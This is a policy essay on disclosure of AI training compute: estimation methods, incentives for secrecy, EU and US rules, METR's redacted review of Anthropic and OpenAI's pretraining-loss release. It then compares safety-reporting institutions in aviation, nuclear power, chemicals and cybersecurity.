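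The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves. Suppose 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. They would finish the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 87 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $83 million.

Developers sometimes publish enough information to estimate compute by one method but not the other. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the architecture of two downloadable models in detail but gives the amount of training text only as trillions of tokens. It also reports that training the larger model took about 2.1 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

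### What rivals learn and what the public gains

A competitor can run the same arithmetic backwards. If it guesses from a model's speed and price that the model has about 10¹² parameters, and the developer announces 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the competitor can infer about 10¹³ training tokens and a cost in the tens of millions of dollars. This gives it a better idea of whether the model's success comes from size, data or technique. A surprisingly low figure may be the most useful to rivals, because they learn from it that a method that needs less compute exists and is worth looking for.

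Other developers learn very little about safety from a compute figure. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic knew what to search for in its own records. If OpenAI had instead announced how much compute a training run used, Anthropic would have had nothing to check or repair.

Governments have more use for compute disclosures. They can use training compute to decide which untested models to examine, and changes in research compute may show that a company is pulling ahead or moving staff and chips away from safety.

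The six-firm example shows why voluntary exchange works badly for compute figures. In that example, a firm lost 3 by sharing an incident report, and each of the other five gained 1. If a firm also loses 3 by sharing a compute figure, but each rival gains only 0.2 in safety value, a firm that shares its figure and receives the other five gains 1 and loses 3. The exchange is then not worthwhile, however patient the firm is. Detection was the weak point for incident reports, but it hardly matters here because everyone can see when a figure is missing. The other firms could punish the silent one only by withholding their own figures, which they would prefer to do anyway.

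### How openness can unravel

Economic theory gives some reason to expect voluntary disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their products for free, those with the best products will do so. Buyers then assume the worst of the rest, which pushes the next-best sellers to disclose too, until nearly everyone has.

Buyers can pressure developers to disclose their compute use only if they know which figures are good. A large figure could indicate a powerful model or a wasteful developer, and customers who want to know how good a model is can try it. Staying silent therefore does a developer little harm, unless its rivals publish their figures and its silence stands out.

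Suppose six firms each decide whether to publish how much compute they use. A firm that stays silent loses 1 unit to criticism for each rival that publishes (the numbers are invented). Publishing also brings a loss, which differs by firm. At first firm A loses 4.8 by publishing and the others lose less, so all six publish, because each would lose 5 by staying silent. Then A takes the technical lead, and its loss from publishing rises to 5.5.

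| Firm | Loss from publishing | Rivals still publishing when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 5 | Stops |
| B | 4.5 | 4 | Stops |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | Stops |
| D | 2.5 | 2 | Stops |
| E | 1.5 | 1 | Stops |
| F | 0.5 | 0 | Stops |

All six firms stop publishing, although only A's circumstances changed. If D, E and F had each lost only 1 by publishing, they would have continued, because each would still have had two rivals that published. This account therefore predicts that a leader's silence will spread among firms with similar secrets, and that firms with little to hide or something to gain will keep publishing.

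### Practice since GPT-4

Three AI developers withheld details of their models between March and May 2023, and the dates fit a shared cause at least as well as a chain reaction in which one company's secrecy prompted the next. In March OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. In May Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the original PaLM's parameters, tokens and compute in 2022. Google may have been following OpenAI, but Anthropic can't have been, because it released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, also without a compute figure. ChatGPT's success a few months earlier had made the technology far more valuable, which could have led all three companies to withhold these details independently.

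Developers that release their models for download kept publishing compute figures for longer. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave chip-hours and an estimated cost for its V3 model that December. These developers had less to protect, since anyone can count the parameters of a downloaded model. Even this group has become less open. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, though a shorter document gave chip-hours.

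Some firms disclose how much compute they use because the figure makes them look good. The small developer Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $500,000. Magic needs to persuade investors and recruits that it can compete without a vast supply of chips, and a low compute figure is its best evidence that it can.

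*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, found training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine in the "upstream" category, which covers what goes into a model, including data and compute. Business customers often ask suppliers for documentation, so these four had a commercial reason to provide it. They also tend not to be racing to build the most capable model, so they have less to lose by disclosing.

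Outsiders have to fill the gaps with estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure based on unofficial reports about the model. For recent models, a company's total compute has often been easier to estimate than the compute used for a single model. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks the leading developers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five covered as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The estimates cover the computing each company uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers mostly rent.

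Rivals can also use a company's spending to track the scale of its computing fairly well without its help. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But rivals can't tell from the total how much went into any one model, which is the information developers guard.

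### What the law requires, and who sees the figure

The European Union requires more than any American state does. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must record the model's training compute and training time, and give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of documents, which need not include compute. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk".

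The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind that label once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, with the information needed to show that the model qualifies. The model in the example above, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be at six times the threshold.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and New York and Illinois use the same threshold. SB 53 uses compute only to decide who has to comply with its duties, such as reporting incidents. It doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used or report it to anyone.

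| Rule | Role of compute | Who receives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must be documented; more than 10²⁵ FLOP triggers notification | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities on request |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations brings a model under the law | Nobody routinely |
| US executive order of 2023 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters had to be reported | The Commerce Department, until the order's revocation in January 2025 |

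The federal government briefly went further. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report when they were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, and METR's *Updates* list its comments to the department on testing and security. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Developers lost nothing by the change, and the people who might have benefited from the reports had never seen them, so few people defended the requirement.

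The remaining rules depend on developers' own calculations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method of estimation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, for a model that had really used 1.17 × 10²⁵. The total must include fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as well as the main training run.

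Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same compute. Training a model to reason, which comes after the main run, probably yields more improvement per extra operation. Efficiency gains further weaken the link between compute and capability. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's training compute and a sixtieth of the EU threshold. A run ten times larger, which would also have been under the threshold, beat every publicly available open base model on Magic's tests of text prediction.

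The thresholds have a different weakness when applied to leading developers. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends in a quarter. A regulator now learns almost nothing new from the fact that a leading developer's model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. It would learn more from an exact figure, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to report.

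### Confidential filing and reports by cloud providers

Confidential filing works better for compute figures than for incident reports. A warning about a flaw is most useful when other developers hear it, so a custodian that keeps it secret wastes much of its value. But a regulator can use a compute figure to classify a model without telling anyone else. Rivals learn nothing unless the figure leaks, which removes the developer's strongest objection. However, the public loses the chance to check whether the regulator is acting on what it knows.

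The regulator also needs a way to check the figure, and could ask the company that owns the chips. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American cloud providers apply "know your customer" rules like those in banking. Providers would verify who was renting very large amounts of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule requiring providers to verify foreign customers and report some of the large models those customers trained. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a later paper by Heim, Egan and others, suggested that providers could also help verify what developers told regulators.

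A cloud provider's records are useful evidence of how much compute a developer used, because the provider needs an accurate count of chip-hours to bill the developer and has no stake in how the developer looks to a safety regulator. But the records may not show what the chips were used for, since a developer can train a model one month and serve customers on the same machines the next. A developer can also divide its work among several providers, so that each provider's records cover only part of it.

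Google shows two further limits of reporting by compute providers. It trains its models in its own data centres, where no outside provider could report on it. It is also one of Anthropic's main rivals and rents chips to it, so it already has a fair idea of how much computing Anthropic does on them. Reporting that use to a government would tell Google little more, but it would mean informing on a customer that is also a competitor.

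Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start from the developer's records instead. They want outsiders to be able to confirm that companies have slowed down, which requires knowing what the compute is used for. Each company would log every task with its chip-hours and purpose, sort the tasks into categories using both AI and human judgement, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their example of a company that hasn't slowed down, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The company would also describe about 30 other research projects, picked at random with probability proportional to the compute they use, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

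Shares of compute are less sensitive than totals. They would show a rival a company's priorities, but not the scale of its research unless the rival learned the total elsewhere. Shares are also easier to manipulate. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using computing outside the log or labelling capability research as something else, and even an honest firm would find it hard to separate safety work from capability work. They want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

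Anthropic has voluntarily published a little information about how it uses compute. In September 2026 it made compute allocation one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute from 13 to 20 July, and research led by AI used about 12%. The 6% figure is so low that Anthropic is very unlikely to have chosen it as advertising. However, a single week is weak evidence of how compute is used over a year, and outsiders can't tell how the company decided what counted as safety work.

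### What METR could see and what it could publish

A company can also disclose selectively by letting an outside evaluator examine its confidential data and publish conclusions that reveal less than the data would. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR described its access as unprecedented and said it included figures on training compute in each area of research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

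METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Most of the supporting evidence stayed private. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason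 suits Anthropic commercially, but it may also be sincere. Information that explains why one company is speeding up could help others do the same, so people who fear a race should want to keep it from them.

Readers therefore have to trust METR on questions where experts disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. If Anthropic expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. That would strengthen the case for regulating research compute. Anthropic's internal figures would help settle the matter, but neither Tadepalli's readers nor legislators have them.

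METR still had two useful rights. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also compare Anthropic's private account with the public one, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Making that correction required an outsider who had read both versions.

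Anthropic still controlled what METR examined. Partway through, according to Bot Mutiny, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. So METR, which was best placed to test the kind of figure Anthropic had published in September, did not verify it. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff time. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

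Anthropic has withheld the redacted information from elected officials as well as the public. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in late November. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report or the missing information. White's letter, which accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee could have offered to read the report in private, but Anthropic's answer suggests that it considers even a legislature too wide an audience.

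### OpenAI publishes its pretraining record

On 22 November, 17 days after METR's report, OpenAI published a different kind of sensitive figure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, includes a record of how well its models had learned to predict text in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next.

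OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to the same article. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

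Outsiders were able to use the record within days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

For public purposes, a model's loss, which describes what training achieved, may be a better measure than the compute that went into it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued that loss was a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Disclosing loss may also reveal less to competitors. A rival that sees OpenAI's loss fall learns that progress is possible and roughly how fast, but it still has to discover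 the method.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures leave out everything developers do after pretraining. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they became far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores can't be compared directly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the code is private.

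Pachocki admitted that the release "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. Anthropic made nearly the opposite judgement about its redactions, but the two companies were deciding about different material. OpenAI chose to release a single summary measure, which had not been independently checked. It showed the company's models improving quickly, which is unlikely to have displeased investors. Anthropic had let outsiders examine its research in detail and then had to decide how much of that detail to release. The public received the outsiders' review without most of the numbers.

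OpenAI's release also put pressure on its rivals, but in the opposite direction from a published figure in the six-firm example of unravelling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. On 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own records, and suggested starting with figures comparable only within each company's own family of models.

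A common limit on compute would require every developer to disclose new figures for each new model. OpenAI may find its next figure harder to publish, particularly if its rivals haven't published theirs or if the figure would reveal a breakthrough they haven't yet made.

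## What happened in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and cybersecurity

AI developers have shared safety information through formal channels for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether they will keep doing it. Four American institutions in other industries have records of between ten and fifty years: a confidential reporting system for aviation, an inspection body for nuclear plants, a code of conduct for chemical companies, and a government exchange of warnings about cyberattacks. All four needed new contributions every year, and some were much more successful at getting them than others.

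### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and controllers to report such near misses directly to it. Few trusted the programme, because the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead.

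NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. People who file reports put their names on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then date-stamp the strip, return it, and remove anything from the report that could identify the writer. NASA keeps no copy of the name, so the FAA cannot obtain it. The exception is reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities.

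The stamped strip also protects the person who filed. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension. The pilot must have filed within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence.

Filing can therefore be worthwhile even for a pilot with no interest in anyone else's safety. To use invented numbers, if a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude sees a 2% chance of being suspended and losing $20,000 in pay, protection is worth $400. Filing takes about 30 minutes, according to a NASA estimate in PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh* (2025). The co-pilot may have made the same mistake, and if only the co-pilot files, the pilot has no protection. This incentive depends on the FAA's willingness to punish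 pilots, because protection from suspension would be worth nothing if the FAA never suspended anyone.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025. The average since 1976 is about 4,000 a month, so people file far more than they used to. This growth doesn't prove that pilots have become more candid, because online forms have made filing easier and many airlines forward reports that employees have already written for them. Nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. NASA has no way to identify people who never file, and they face no penalty.

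Nearly all these reports come from individuals, such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. A pilot who admits to missing an altitude gives rival airlines no advantage, and the published version names neither the pilot nor the employer. The system's long life is good evidence that people will report their own errors when they are protected, but much weaker evidence that competing companies will report theirs.

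Since 2007, airlines have pooled flight recordings and employees' safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which more than 40 had joined by the mid-2010s. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and looks for hazards that no single airline would see often enough to recognise. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named rival, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Taking part takes staff time, and an airline gives up some control over its records. Aircraft record their flights automatically, however, so an airline has fewer chances to leave out an embarrassing incident than a firm that decides each time whether to write a report.

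Smaller operators rely more on written reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects them from employees of charter companies and similar operators, received 1,072 from 292 members in the first half of 2025, or fewer than four per member. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation thought that bad weather and holiday traffic had raised the winter figures and that operators had become safer, but also that fewer people might be reporting. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives 2,079 reports of 1,458 events for the whole year, so more than one witness apparently reported some events. The foundation planned to watch for "reporting fatigue" in 2026.

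### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

The nuclear industry also acted after a warning had failed to reach the operators who needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling water, but noticed their mistake in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

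By the end of that year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. Members pay dues, report equipment failures and other events, and lend staff to the teams that inspect each other's plants. About every two years a team visits each plant and watches the crews at work, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Because inspectors look for problems themselves, nuclear operators have much less choice about which failures to disclose than members of the Frontier Model Forum, who each decide which failures to mention.

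INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shows them to its members' chief executives. The executives meet several times a year, and a meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers who know it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was happening at the company's two reactors but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

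Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance, according to slides on INPO presented in 2011 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The utilities own the main property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they share the losses it covers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, names the insurer among the organisations that hold the industry's safety effort together. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the owner's liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The rule resembles the scheme in which security-sharing firms would pay for each other's breaches, except that a nuclear accident is hard to hide and a court can establish the damage.

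According to the slides at CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure has led to management changes and shutdowns. The utilities' leaders govern INPO. A 2007 account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 12 chief executives and two company presidents on INPO's board.

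Private pressure still had limits. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in confidential reports without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The shutdown gave INPO's criticism more force. INPO then told the company's board that its management had failed, and the top executives left the following year.

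Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the fullest account of INPO and judges its self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. In the six-firm example, this belief corresponds to a large gain from preventing a rival's accident. Rees also stresses the role of the regulator, the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut. They add that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Most utilities at the time sold power in their own territories, so they did not lose customers by warning another plant's owner.

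American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and plants that run without interruption tend to have fewer breakdowns. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earn more when their reactors run. Inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years. Outsiders can't check how strictly INPO rates its members because it doesn't publish the ratings.

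### Chemical companies and a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies were already unpopular, and industry polls that King and Lenox cite show favourable opinion of them falling from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Trade associations rarely police their members, but Nash found that they had adopted environmental codes in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

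The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices. Most described activities and left each company to set its own targets. A member had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company checked. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote.

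King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care members nevertheless improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large firms, so they owned about a third of the plants.

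They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. One pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. This avoids penalising companies for owning big factories or making products that are dirty to produce.

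| | Finding for 1990–1996 |
|---|---|
| Who joined | Larger, better-known and dirtier firms, and those in dirtier lines of business |
| Improvement relative to similar plants | Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year |
| Size of that gap | About a ninth of the typical spread in yearly improvement |
| Non-members' yearly cut in emissions | About 11 percentage points faster than before 1990 |
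| Members' yearly cut in emissions | About 2 percentage points faster than before 1990 |

The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. Only a comparison with non-members showed that membership had apparently contributed nothing to it. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may even have done more to improve non-members, by drawing public attention to them.

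The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on little data, because most members had joined at the start and few firms changed status afterwards. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. Even in the full models, the factors the researchers measured explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in yearly emissions improvement.

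Later studies tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. Firms under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to join, but that pressure should not by itself affect accidents at a particular plant. The study relied on this to estimate the effect of membership, and found that membership made accidents less likely.

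Companies had more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution, which may explain the combination of more pollution and fewer accidents. An explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and gets into the newspapers, while a few more tons of routine emissions do none of these things. The programme may have helped companies do what they already wanted to do and had little effect otherwise.

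From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member, as critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste without requiring it to reduce waste by any particular amount.

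The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

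### A reputation that competitors share

Barnett and King (2008) argued in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a company that has an accident can harm its competitors by damaging a reputation they all depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident costs each of 150 other companies 0.1. Together they lose 15, but none would spend more than 0.1 to prevent it. Companies that share a reputation therefore have a reason to found an institution, but each also has a reason to leave the work to others.

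Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. That harm rose after Bhopal and fell after the industry created Responsible Care. Companies therefore benefited from the programme, even though King and Lenox found no sign that members had cleaned up faster than non-members. Investors may have believed the programme worked or expected it to hold off new regulation.

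King and Lenox had seen this possibility. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, so they can protect themselves only by fishing less. But a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, whether or not the factories get cleaner. When an institution succeeds in this, a rival's accident does a company less harm, so the company has less reason to help prevent the next one.

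A shared reputation can still motivate members to make real contributions if outsiders can tell whether they have made them. Nuclear companies shared a reputation, as chemical companies did, but inspectors visited the nuclear plants and the NRC could close them. Chemical companies could put the programme's name on their letterhead and assess their own progress.

### Cyber warnings that few participants sent

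The industry centres for exchanging breach reports, which the two-firm model described, have lasted. The financial industry's centre, founded in 1999, has thousands of member firms, which pay fees and can submit warnings anonymously. Anonymity protects a bank that admits to a breach but also makes it hard for members to tell who is contributing. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a smaller group of security companies, requires each member to supply a minimum amount of information.

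The government's own exchange left a more detailed public record. In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened Automated Indicator Sharing, through which computers send each other signs of an attack, such as the internet address a hacker has used. Joining is free, and participants can receive everything in their feed without sending anything. Only 2 of 188 participants sent any signs of an attack in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

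The quality of the information suffered. Eleven of the 17 participants the inspector general asked about it said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Some participants also said they did not know how to send information back and wanted training, so free riding was not the only reason for their silence. CISA had no staff working full-time on the programme in those years, and the programme's manager spent only a fifth of her time on it in 2018.

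The yearly figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

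The inspector general's September 2024 audit found that participation in CISA's threat-sharing system fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the volume shared fell by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes most of the lost volume to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the indicators in the feed for federal agencies dropped from about 9.5 million in 2021 to 0.4 million in 2022.

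The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA. It had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organisations that would supply data, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the exchange without explaining why. One major organisation learned of the exchange only through its own research. CISA planned an online marketplace to advertise it, then reorganised its offices and never opened the marketplace. The auditors repeatedly failed to get interviews with senior managers about these decisions. CISA also could not say what the exchange had cost in 2021 and 2022.

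Volume recovered in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal feed. Without its more than 8 million contributions, the year's total would have been less than 2.3 million. The exchange again depended on one dominant contributor, which it could lose as suddenly as the last. Participants seemed to have little interest in the exchange's future. Only ten of the 135 whom the inspector general asked for their views replied, although those who spoke to the auditors said the exchange was useful.

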